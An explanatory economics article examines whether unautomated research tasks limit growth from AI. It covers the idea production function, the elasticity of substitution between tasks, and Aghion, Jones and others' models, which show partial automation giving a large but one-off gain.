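# Unautomated steps in research and whether they prevent explosive growth

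## How research produces ideas and growth

A bottleneck in research is a task or input whose scarcity limits total research output, however plentiful everything else becomes. Economists and AI researchers debate such bottlenecks because AI systems now do part of the work of science and engineering, including building better AI systems. If AI took over all of this work, progress could become self-reinforcing, because better technology would supply more researchers, who would improve technology faster still. Sceptics answer that research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks AI cannot do or speed up will limit the pace of the rest. Both sides rely largely on a small set of equations that economists first wrote down to explain ordinary growth.

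### Why growth depends on ideas

An economy can grow for a time by accumulating machines, but each additional machine adds less output than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. A country would have to reinvest a larger fraction of its output every year to keep growing at a steady rate this way, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. Sustained growth therefore needs increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output.

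Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A lathe serves one workshop at a time, but every workshop in the world can use the same lathe design. Economists call goods that can be shared this way nonrival. Doubling the workshops, machinists and lathes doubles output if the design stays the same, and more than doubles it if the design also improves. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, follow the economist Paul Romer in attributing the economy's increasing returns to nonrivalry.

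### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of technological progress. The usual version comes from a 1995 article by the economist Charles Jones, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. With R for research effort, it is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, A is productivity, or how much output a given quantity of labour and machinery yields. For AI software, it can be efficiency, or how much useful work a program gets from a given quantity of computing. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and the constant δ represents how productive each researcher is.

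The exponent λ measures duplication. Teams working at the same time may pursue the same result or get in each other's way, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the pace. Doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers if λ is 0.5, but only twice as many if λ is 1, because nothing is lost to duplication.

The exponent β measures the difficulty of new ideas. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage rate of growth:

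growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is above zero, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage gain the further technology has already advanced. Researchers picked the easy fruit first. For A to keep growing at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, and it follows that technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research. It is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the total exponent on A once AI does the research.)

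On this account, rich countries have kept growing at a steady rate only because they have kept adding researchers.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising nearly everywhere while results per researcher were falling. Its most famous case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

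Later authors have converted these findings into values of r and β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes an r of about 0.32 for the United States economy from Bloom and colleagues. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), β is about 3.1, so each doubling of productivity multiplies the research effort needed for the same percentage growth by more than eight. For chips, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) derives an r of about 5 from the same study, or a β of 0.2, so each doubling of chip performance raises the required effort by only 15 percent.

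Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet by β they are the field where ideas get harder to find most slowly. This is because β measures the increase in difficulty per doubling of technology, and chip technology has doubled many times. Each doubling raises the required effort by 15 percent, so it takes about 21 doublings to multiply that effort by eighteen.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because researchers can rarely observe research effort directly and often do not know whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Bloom and colleagues, who had to drop the falling price of light as a case because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and nobody could assemble a data series that covered it. Similarly, the r of 5 for chips holds only if chip research gained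 nothing from advances in other industries. Epoch AI's own replication for the whole economy gave an r of 0.25. Trammell and Korinek also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average ability fell as the research profession grew and get about 0.6 after correcting for it.

The data on growth rates determine the ratio λ/β but not the individual exponents, so Trammell and Korinek point out that both could be large or both close to zero. If both are close to zero, ideas are hardly getting harder to find, and extra researchers add very little.

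### Research as a set of tasks

So far we have treated R as a single quantity. But research consists of many tasks, and the dispute about bottlenecks depends on how those tasks combine.

To develop a new drug, scientists choose a protein to act on, design molecules that might bind to it, synthesise the promising ones, test them in cells and animals, and then test those that pass in patients. A regulator then reviews the results. If software made the design of molecules a hundred times faster, a drug company would have a hundred times as many candidates but the same laboratories and the same number of trial volunteers, so most of the candidates would go untested. Design and testing are complementary tasks, which means that each needs the other and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. Better design can still partly make up for limited testing, because if the software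 also produces better candidates, fewer of them fail and the company gets more drugs out of each trial it can run.

Economists express the degree with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose research consists of n equally important tasks, and xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i. The constant-elasticity formula for total research effort is then:

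R = [ (1/n) · Σ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a kind of average. One raises the amount of each task to a power, takes the mean over all tasks, and then undoes the power. σ controls how heavily the scarcest task weighs in the result. With only two tasks, each starting at 1, total effort R also starts at 1. The table gives R after one task becomes a hundred times more plentiful while the other stays the same, and the limit R approaches as the first task grows without bound.

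| σ | How the tasks combine | R when one task rises to 100 | Limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions: the scarcest task sets the total | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | Borderline case (economists call it Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | none |
| 2 | Substitutes | 30.25 | none |

When σ is below one, progress on only some tasks can raise research effort only up to a limit. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold gain on half of the tasks only about doubles research effort, and a further thousandfold gain would add almost nothing. When σ equals one, there is no limit, but progress on the plentiful task alone still raises research effort much less than progress on both. When σ is above one, research can continue without the scarce task.

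Aghion and colleagues regard a σ below one as the natural case, partly because growth has not exploded. If σ were above one, machines could replace researchers so easily that ordinary capital accumulation would be enough to make growth explode, even with no new automation. They also note that the fastest computers perform about a hundred billion times as many operations per second as those of the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. In their words, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The computing example is only suggestive, since it concerns the whole economy and many other things changed over the same decades. Neither argument gives a value for σ in any particular kind of research.

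### The benchmark: every research task automated

The case that bottlenecks are supposed to defeat is the one in which AI does everything. Let C be the stock of computing power and A the efficiency of AI software, so that the number of AI researchers is C times A. Better software then means more researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of R in the idea production function gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

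When A doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, and growth speeds up even without new chips or people.

In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, and that Ord retells, AI supplies the labour for making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Solomonoff left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which amounts to setting β to zero and λ to one. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and the total is just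 under seven years. With β at one, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. With the economy-wide value of 3.1, the second doubling takes more than eight years and the third about 37.

Full automation is therefore not sufficient for an explosion. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI may replace the fishermen but "it would not change what is in the pond". Someone can doubt an explosion solely because of limits on what is left to discover, without appealing to bottlenecks.

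For the economy as a whole, r appears to be too low for automated research alone to cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines did all research while people still did the other work, an r of one third would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, long-run technological growth would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, after what could be a long period of faster progress. An economy-wide explosion also needs another feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more machines that do people's work. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth models of this type generally explode once reinvestment can increase the supply of labour. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the loops and find that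 growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. r appears higher in AI software, where estimates fall both above and below one.

### What counts as an explosion

Writers use "growth explosion" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means growth whose rate keeps rising without bound. In the strict mathematical sense, it means that technology or output reaches infinity in finite time, as in Solomonoff's four years. Aghion and colleagues call the strict case a "Type II" explosion, and use "Type I" for growth whose rate rises without bound but is finite at every date.

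The idea production function does not show this difference, because with constant exponents any growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this result comes from treating progress as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds. One system helps to build the next, which takes time, and only then can the gain compound. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can be faster than any exponential but cannot become infinite, however large the gain per round. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. If a model's curve becomes vertical at some date, this is better read as a sign that something left out of the model will take over before then.

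A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed, which makes it the case for AI that needs the fewest outside inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe it as progress through better algorithms and efficiency that doesn't depend on more physical computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and call the broader phenomenon self-sustaining acceleration. They add that an acceleration at one moment need not last, since the feedback can weaken as some input runs short.

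The full-automation benchmark has no such shortage, because it treats C × A as the whole of research effort, so more of every task gets done whenever software improves. Epoch AI calls this a critical assumption of its own calculation, because research also depends on experiments, and better software may not much reduce the computing power they need. The benchmark also leaves out people. Aghion and colleagues conclude that with σ below one, growth does not explode if AI performs only a fixed fraction of the tasks.

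## Why automating a fixed share of research tasks gives a one-off gain

Aghion and colleagues reached this conclusion by dividing research tasks between machines and people. Their examples of tasks that machines already do include typing papers, fetching library material, analysing data and sequencing genomes. Let a be the share of research tasks that machines do, and 1 − a the unautomated share that people do. There are S researchers and K machines, counted so that one machine does as much work on an automated task as one researcher would.

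### The ceiling on research effort

All tasks matter equally, so the best plan is to spread machines evenly over the automated tasks and people evenly over the rest. Each automated task then gets K/a of machine work, and each remaining task gets S/(1 − a) of human work. Putting these amounts into the constant-elasticity formula gives total research effort:

R = [ a · (K/a)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · (S/(1 − a))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

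Now let the number of machines grow without limit. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the machine term shrinks as K grows. (At a σ of 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the machine term is a divided by K/a, which approaches zero.) Only the human term survives:

R → (1 − a)^(σ/(σ−1)) · S/(1 − a) = S · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

With no automation R would simply equal S, so (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)) is the most by which automation can multiply research effort.

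The result no longer depends on K. Once machine work is abundant, the tasks that haven't been automated determine total output, and adding machines doesn't increase it. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* compares this to a class project in which the teacher lets nobody leave until every student has finished.

But the researchers who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If a tenth of the tasks remain, each gets ten times as many people as before. This makes the ceiling higher than in the earlier two-task example, where nobody moved. With a σ of 0.5, making half the tasks unlimited could only double research effort in that example. When researchers move, effort can quadruple, because the other half of the tasks also gets twice as many people.

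| Unautomated share of tasks | Ceiling on research effort, σ near zero | Ceiling on research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

When σ is near zero, the whole gain comes from people changing tasks. When σ is 0.5, abundant machine work also makes up for part of the shortage elsewhere, as when better drug design partly makes up for limited trials. With a tenth of the tasks remaining, this multiplies the gain by another ten. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same term for the production of goods in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They use a σ of 0.3, which would make the ceiling about 27 times when a tenth of the tasks remain.

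The formula optimistically assumes that people can switch tasks easily, so that a statistician whose analyses AI takes over can run clinical trials instead. If nobody could switch, the hundredfold gain in the table would be tenfold, and with σ near zero there would be no gain.

### How many machines it takes

Automating another task helps only if there is more machine work per automated task than human work per remaining task, or K/a > S/(1 − a). Otherwise the new task draws machines away from the other automated tasks when machines are already scarcer per task than people. This condition, which Aghion and colleagues give in a footnote, matters in practice.

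Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Suppose such software could do 90 percent of research tasks. If it did all of those tasks, there would be about 110,000 virtual researchers for each percent of tasks done by AI and a million people for each percent of the rest. More research would get done if people kept doing many of the tasks that AI could do. The best split gives machines half the tasks and doubles research effort, as hiring another 10 million people would. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50 to 90 percent would add nothing until there were more chips.

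With nine virtual researchers per person, machines can take over the full 90 percent, and research effort is ten times its original level whatever the value of σ. If σ is near zero, that is the ceiling. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundredfold, and reaching half of it takes 81 virtual researchers per person. According to Trammell and Korinek, the capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, if every chip did research and if software got no more efficient, the number of virtual researchers per person would reach nine in a little under three years and 81 in just over five. Both times would be shorter if software became more efficient and longer if some chips were used for other work.

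*Explosive growth from AI automation* makes a similar point about assuming an unlimited supply of machines. If AI adds at most nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI can do every task.

### Why growth returns to its old rate

Suppose the hundredfold ceiling were reached overnight, in every field of research. The growth rate of technology would become:

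growth rate of A = δ (100 · S)^λ A^(−β)

The jump multiplies technology's growth rate by 100^λ on the first day. After that, research effort grows no faster than before, because the number of researchers grows no faster. If β is above zero, the rapid advance of technology then slows its growth until the rate returns to its level before the jump, which was r times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

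The level of technology ends up permanently higher, at 100^r times what it would otherwise have been, or about 4.4 times at the economy-wide r of 0.32. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which permanently changes the growth rate.

One can calculate the whole path. Let g be the growth rate before the jump, n the growth rate of the number of researchers, and t the years since the jump. Solving the equation gives:

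growth rate of A = g · 100^λ e^(λnt) / [1 + 100^λ (e^(λnt) − 1)]

Productivity in the US private business sector grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. With an r of 0.32, maintaining that rate requires the number of researchers to grow by 3.75 percent a year. The table takes these growth rates as its starting point and shows two cases, without duplication (λ = 1) and with it (λ = 0.5).

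| Years after the jump | Annual growth, λ = 1 | Annual growth, λ = 0.5 | Technology relative to no jump, λ = 1 | Technology relative to no jump, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120% | 12% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 26% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 4.7% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Long run | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

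Without duplication, the first year brings as much progress as about 42 ordinary years, but a decade later growth is below 4 percent. With duplication, the surge is weaker and lasts longer, but technology ends up at the same level. In both cases the one-off gain is large, equal to roughly 120 years of progress at the old pace, and someone living through the first two decades might find it hard to tell it from a lasting acceleration.

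The gain is also larger in fields where the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. In a field with an r of 1, technology would end up the full hundred times higher. These figures leave out any feedback from better technology to the supply of researchers. Automating only a fixed share of tasks rules out that feedback here, because people are the scarce input.

An overnight jump is the extreme case, since companies would need time to build the machines and people would need time to learn new work. If the hundredfold rise took several decades, technology would still end up 4.4 times higher, but growth would never come close to 120 percent.

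Reaching the same ceiling has a larger effect in the production of goods, where a hundredfold rise in effective input raises output a hundredfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, so a hundredfold rise in output would qualify if it took less than about 17 years. In research, the same rise in effective input raises output by less than a hundredfold, because new ideas get harder to find.

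The gain is one-off only if β is above zero. If β were exactly zero, a permanent rise in research effort would raise growth permanently, as Aghion and colleagues note. A β of zero fits history poorly unless λ is also close to zero, because research effort rose for decades without speeding up growth. If λ is that low, even a hundredfold rise in effort would hardly change growth.

### When σ is one or higher

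With σ at exactly one, machines never drop out of the formula. Research effort is then proportional to K^a · S^(1−a), so it keeps rising as machines accumulate, even if no further tasks are automated. A richer economy can pay for more research machines, which produce more ideas and make the economy richer again. This gives a growth effect. If both the population and the number of researchers grow at rate n, long-run technological growth is:

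growth rate of A = r · n / (1 − r · a)

With an r of one third, automating half of research raises long-run growth from 33 to 40 percent of the population growth rate. Automating nine tenths raises it to 48 percent. The rise is permanent but modest, and for the first decades it would be much less noticeable than the one-off surge shown in the table above.

This feedback is stronger if machines also make goods. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is one in both research and production, output can reach infinity in finite time even though people still do some tasks in each. If the automated share is the same in both and r is one third, the threshold is three quarters of all tasks. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof, and the result still holds.

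With σ above one, total effort becomes proportional to K as machines accumulate, and the number of researchers stops mattering. In Clancy's example, AI can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If scientists could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, the result would be much the same as if AI could do both.

Aghion and colleagues take the fact that growth has not exploded so far as a sign that σ is below one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because at the economy-wide r, research alone would not make growth explode even if machines could replace researchers completely.

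Evidence on incomes is more direct, though it covers the whole economy. If σ were above one, an input that became much more plentiful should earn a growing share of income. A computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. For research itself, the case rests more on what scientists do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Inverting many more matrices is a poor substitute for choosing a good hypothesis.

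### What the model holds fixed

The ceiling is proportional to S, so it also depends on how many people choose to do research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that take two steps, where machines can do the first but the second needs people. Each innovation earns profits only until the next one displaces it. Faster machines shorten that period, which makes the human step less rewarding, so fewer people do it. Partial automation could then slow growth or even end it. This result assumes that private profit pays for the human step, so publicly funded science would not suffer in the same way.

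In the model, people's productivity at the tasks they still do also stays constant. If better instruments let each researcher run twice as many experiments, the ceiling would double without any change in the automated share.

The most important assumption is that the automated share stays fixed. In a review for the Unjournal, Trammell objected that Aghion and colleagues introduce automation from outside the model, although it is presumably a product of technological progress. If progress keeps automating the remaining tasks, the ceiling keeps rising and further gains can follow.

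## How large the gain from partial automation can be

The gain from each further step of automation depends on how good the machines are as well as how many tasks they do. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out the gain for a laboratory, company or research institute with a fixed budget. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, was also one of Aghion's coauthors. His new model also divides research into tasks for machines and tasks for people, but it lets machines improve by any amount at the tasks they already do. The organization can shift money between machines and people within its budget.

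Jones uses a parameter θ to describe how strongly tasks depend on one another, which corresponds to σ = 1/(1 − θ). In the main case, θ = −1, so σ = 0.5.

### Better machines on the tasks they already do

Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. If machines become 1 percent more productive, a laboratory can buy the same machine work for 1 percent less. That frees a third of a percent of its budget and speeds up research by about the same percentage.

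Large improvements bring proportionally less. When σ is below one, the laboratory spends a smaller part of its budget on machines as they get better, so each further improvement saves less money. If machines become infinitely good, the whole budget goes to people. With s for the share of spending that went to machines at the start, the pace of research rises by this multiple:

gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

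If tasks that account for a third of research spending are automated and σ is 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research 1.5 squared, or 2.25, times as fast. Most of that gain comes early, since machines ten times better than today's make research 1.7 times as fast and machines a hundred times better make it 2.0 times as fast. Going from there to infinitely good machines adds only about 10% more speed.

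Even a 2.25-fold gain is too high for AI alone, because the same third of spending also pays for microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and materials. Jones therefore considers a case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks. If AI becomes infinitely good at that half, the average quality of machines only quadruples, because the unimproved half limits the average. Research then proceeds 1.44 times as fast as before.

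A single improvement in machines raises productivity growth only temporarily. At the economy-wide r of 0.32, a gain of 44 percent leaves productivity only about 12 percent higher in the long run. If the gain lasted, productivity would keep growing at 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8. Jones calculates that 150 years at the higher rate would make living standards about 50 times as high as today's. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times as high.

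Some of the gain in these examples comes from hiring. A laboratory that no longer has to spend anything on machines can employ 1.5 times as many people, and unlimited machine work lets each of them get 1.5 times as much done, which together give the 2.25-fold gain. Jones assumes that wages stay the same, which is reasonable for one laboratory, and defends the assumption for research as a whole by noting that research makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. But trained researchers are scarce, and if every laboratory tried to hire them at once, much of the money would go into higher pay. With a fixed number of researchers, perfect machines would raise the pace only 1.5 times.

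### Taking over more tasks

The gains become much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let a be the share of tasks that machines do at the start, q the multiple by which machines improve, and h the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. In terms of σ, Jones's general formula is:

gain = [ q^(−(1−σ)) · s · (1 − h(1 − a))/a + h(1 − s) ]^(−1/(1−σ))

As machines improve, the machine term again shrinks towards zero, and only further automation can shrink h(1 − s), the term for people's tasks.

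In Jones's examples, machines start out doing half of all tasks and accounting for a third of spending. With a σ of 0.5, this implies that, on the tasks machines do, a dollar spent on machines already buys four times as much work as a dollar spent on people. The table uses the formula to give the factor by which research speeds up from this starting point.

| Share of people's present tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as today's | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
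|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Neither better machines alone (the top row) nor wider automation alone (the first column) raises the pace more than 2.25 times. If machines of today's quality took over every task, the cost of research would fall only by as much as machines are cheaper than people. If they were no cheaper than people, automating everything would gain nothing.

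Each kind of progress therefore depends on the other, but the two are not equally important. In each row, the number of tasks AI can do limits how much research can speed up, and better machines only bring research closer to that limit. If machines did every task and were a hundred times better than today's, research would speed up as much as if machines were infinitely good but left people a tenth of their present tasks.

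These ceilings are the same as those of Aghion and colleagues, measured from a different starting point. If AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks that people now do, people are left with 5 percent of all tasks, and at a σ of 0.5 the ceiling is 400 times the research effort of a world without machines. Today's machines multiply that effort by 1.78, so the ceiling is 225 times today's research effort (400 divided by 1.78).

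### What a tenfold acceleration requires

Economic growth became 10 to 20 times faster with the Industrial Revolution, and many writers use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would cause a comparable change. Jones takes a tenfold rise in the pace of progress as the threshold.

With a σ of 0.5, even infinitely good machines that take over half of people's present tasks give only a ninefold gain, which falls short of the target. Reaching it requires them to take over about 53 percent. If AI takes over 55 percent, machines must become about a thousand times better than today's. At 60 percent they must become about 120 times better, at 80 percent 11 times, and at 100 percent only 4.4 times. Going from 60 to 80 percent therefore helps as much as making every machine ten times better.

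Jones applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who imagined millions of AI systems working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. On Jones's numbers, if these systems could do only 40 percent of the research tasks that people do now, they would multiply the pace by at most 6.25, however many there were and however fast they thought.

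The threshold depends heavily on σ. The next table shows the share of people's present tasks that AI would have to take over to make research ten times faster, again assuming that machines start out doing half of all tasks on a third of the budget.

| σ | Machines 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 95% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 61% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 37% | 16% |

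If σ is 0.75, infinitely good machines would have to take over only a sixth of people's tasks. No one will build such machines, and machines ten times better than today's would have to take over well above half of the tasks in every row of the table.

Two of Jones's assumptions may make the threshold too low. The first is that a laboratory can hire more people at the same wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, the threshold rises from 53 to 61 percent. The second is that research involves no duplication, so ten times the effort gives ten times the pace. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold pace requires a hundredfold increase in effort, and even infinitely good machines would have to take over 85 percent of people's tasks.

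### Evidence on how strongly research tasks depend on one another

Measuring σ directly requires varying some of the inputs to research and seeing how the results change. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this with teams in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They estimated each scientist's and inventor's usual citation impact from the papers and patents they had produced with different partners. They then asked which kind of average of the members' records best predicted the impact of a team's work.

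Suppose two people work as a team, and one's work usually gets 10 citations while the other's gets 40. If a strong partner fully made up for a weak one, the best prediction for their joint work would be the ordinary average of 25. If the weaker partner determined everything, it would be 10. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the relationship separately for hundreds of fields. In every field, the weaker members counted for more than in an ordinary average. In the median field, the best predictor was close to the harmonic average, which is 16 in this example and corresponds to a σ of about 0.5.

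The study is the main empirical support for Jones's central value, but as Jones acknowledges, it varies people rather than machines. A weak co-author may lower the quality of a paper in ways that a shortage of machine work would not. Selection may also affect the result, since a prominent scientist who writes with a beginner may save the best ideas for other projects. The result is good evidence that the parts of a research project depend on one another, but weaker evidence that σ between AI's tasks and people's tasks is 0.5 rather than 0.3 or 0.8.

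Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the speed of a whole program is the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts. In his model, the law corresponds to a σ near zero, although its harmonic average seems to point to 0.5. That average already includes moving time from the faster parts to the slower ones, whereas Jones's formula adds this reallocation separately, when the laboratory shifts its budget. If a third of a program's running time disappears, the program runs 1.5 times as fast, not the 2.25 times that a σ of 0.5 would give.

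A more general argument is that σ cannot be above one when a single failed task ruins the whole project. In a talk published in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gives the example of a rocket with a thousand parts but no engine, which will not fly however good the other parts are. This is also a reason for caution about test scores, which are usually ordinary averages over many questions. An AI system that gets 98 percent of the steps right may do very well on an exam and still fail at a project that needs every step to be correct. Checking can catch such errors, but it is itself a research task.

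### What cheaper calculation shows

Aghion and colleagues' argument from faster computers concerned the whole economy. Jones applies it to research, pointing out that a computer takes seconds or minutes to do the matrix calculations for a single regression on a large dataset, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics does not seem to have sped up nearly that much since statistical software arrived. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes let scientists see things that no human eye could, but astronomers still cannot explain dark matter. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had held up biologists for decades. But Jones does not expect it to make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many experimental steps come after the prediction.

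How much this tells us about σ depends on how large a task calculation was. Suppose it made up a tenth of research spending before it became a billion times cheaper. The formula then gives these gains in the pace of research:

| σ | Gain from calculation a billion times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times |
| 2 | 100 million times |

The history of computing therefore rules out a σ of 2, at least for calculation. A σ of 1 looks doubtful too, although a field could become eight times faster over several decades without everyone agreeing that it had. Jones concedes that the pace of progress in economics is hard to measure. Nobody could tell a gain of 1.2 times from one of 1.7 times, so this history can't be used to tell whether σ is 0.5 or 0.8. The threshold for a tenfold acceleration differs greatly between values in this range, as the earlier table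 showed.

### Estimates for labour and capital

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate how easily research capital replaces researchers in the United States as a whole, using data from 1968 to 2019. They measure new ideas by patent applications, calculate the stock of research capital from past investment, and count the hours of scientists, engineers and similar workers from labour surveys. They estimate two equations together, one for how capital and labour produce patents, and one for how spending on the two changes as their relative quantities change.

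In the versions of the equations that fit the data best, σ is between 0.7 and 0.8. Using productivity growth instead of patents gives a σ of about 0.6, and using highly cited patents gives one between 0.5 and 0.8. The result depends on how the equations treat changes in the productivity of capital. The best-fitting versions let that productivity rise and fall in a long wave. Simpler versions give values of σ from 0.74 to 2.5 but fit much worse.

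Growiec and colleagues offer another explanation for the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimate that the supply of research capital failed to keep up with the supply of researchers, after adjusting both for changes in productivity. Researchers may have needed more sophisticated equipment, so adding people without it helped less and less. If so, part of the apparently high β reflects an equipment bottleneck.

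However, Growiec and colleagues measure capital as accumulated spending on research and development, which in the national accounts includes researchers' pay as well as instruments and computers, so it is only a rough guide to laboratory equipment. They also estimate substitution between capital and labour, while Jones's σ concerns substitution between tasks. Machines took over some tasks from people during those five decades, which may account for part of the substitution they measure. If so, substitution between tasks is harder than their figure suggests, and using 0.75 in Jones's formula while assuming further automation might count the same effect twice.

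Other work on research spending does not settle the value of σ. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assume a σ of one between computing power and scientists for their main results, which removes the ceiling on research effort. They note that if scientists were harder to replace, research would depend less on capital than they estimate. For AI laboratories, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ at 2.58 or about zero, depending on how they represent experiments.

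The available estimates for research in general mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8. None comes from an experiment in which AI did more of some tasks while others stayed the same. Jones proposes such experiments and suggests they could start with PaperBench, a test that splits the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. Researchers could vary how much work goes into each group of tasks to see how far progress on one group makes up for a lack of progress on another.

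### Whether researchers can reorganise around cheap AI

A low σ in the short run may partly reflect slow adjustment. A laboratory that has just adopted a new tool still has the staff, instruments and routines that suited the old one, and may take years to find the best use for the new one. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a small pilot in which AI tools produced material faster than the team could evaluate it together. Members also worked with their tools in private sessions, which made it harder to keep a shared understanding of the project. With more time, the team might have changed how it divided the work and when it stopped to check results.

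With enough time, a laboratory can also change its methods. Each method may need its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, but different methods need different proportions. For example, a drug company that can design far more molecules than it can test could favour diseases for which computer models predict trial results unusually well. Being able to switch methods makes σ higher in the long run than it is for any single method.

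Researchers change direction when a tool makes some work easier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites two relevant studies. Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins with known structures. Hao and colleagues examined scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference does not measure what AI adds.

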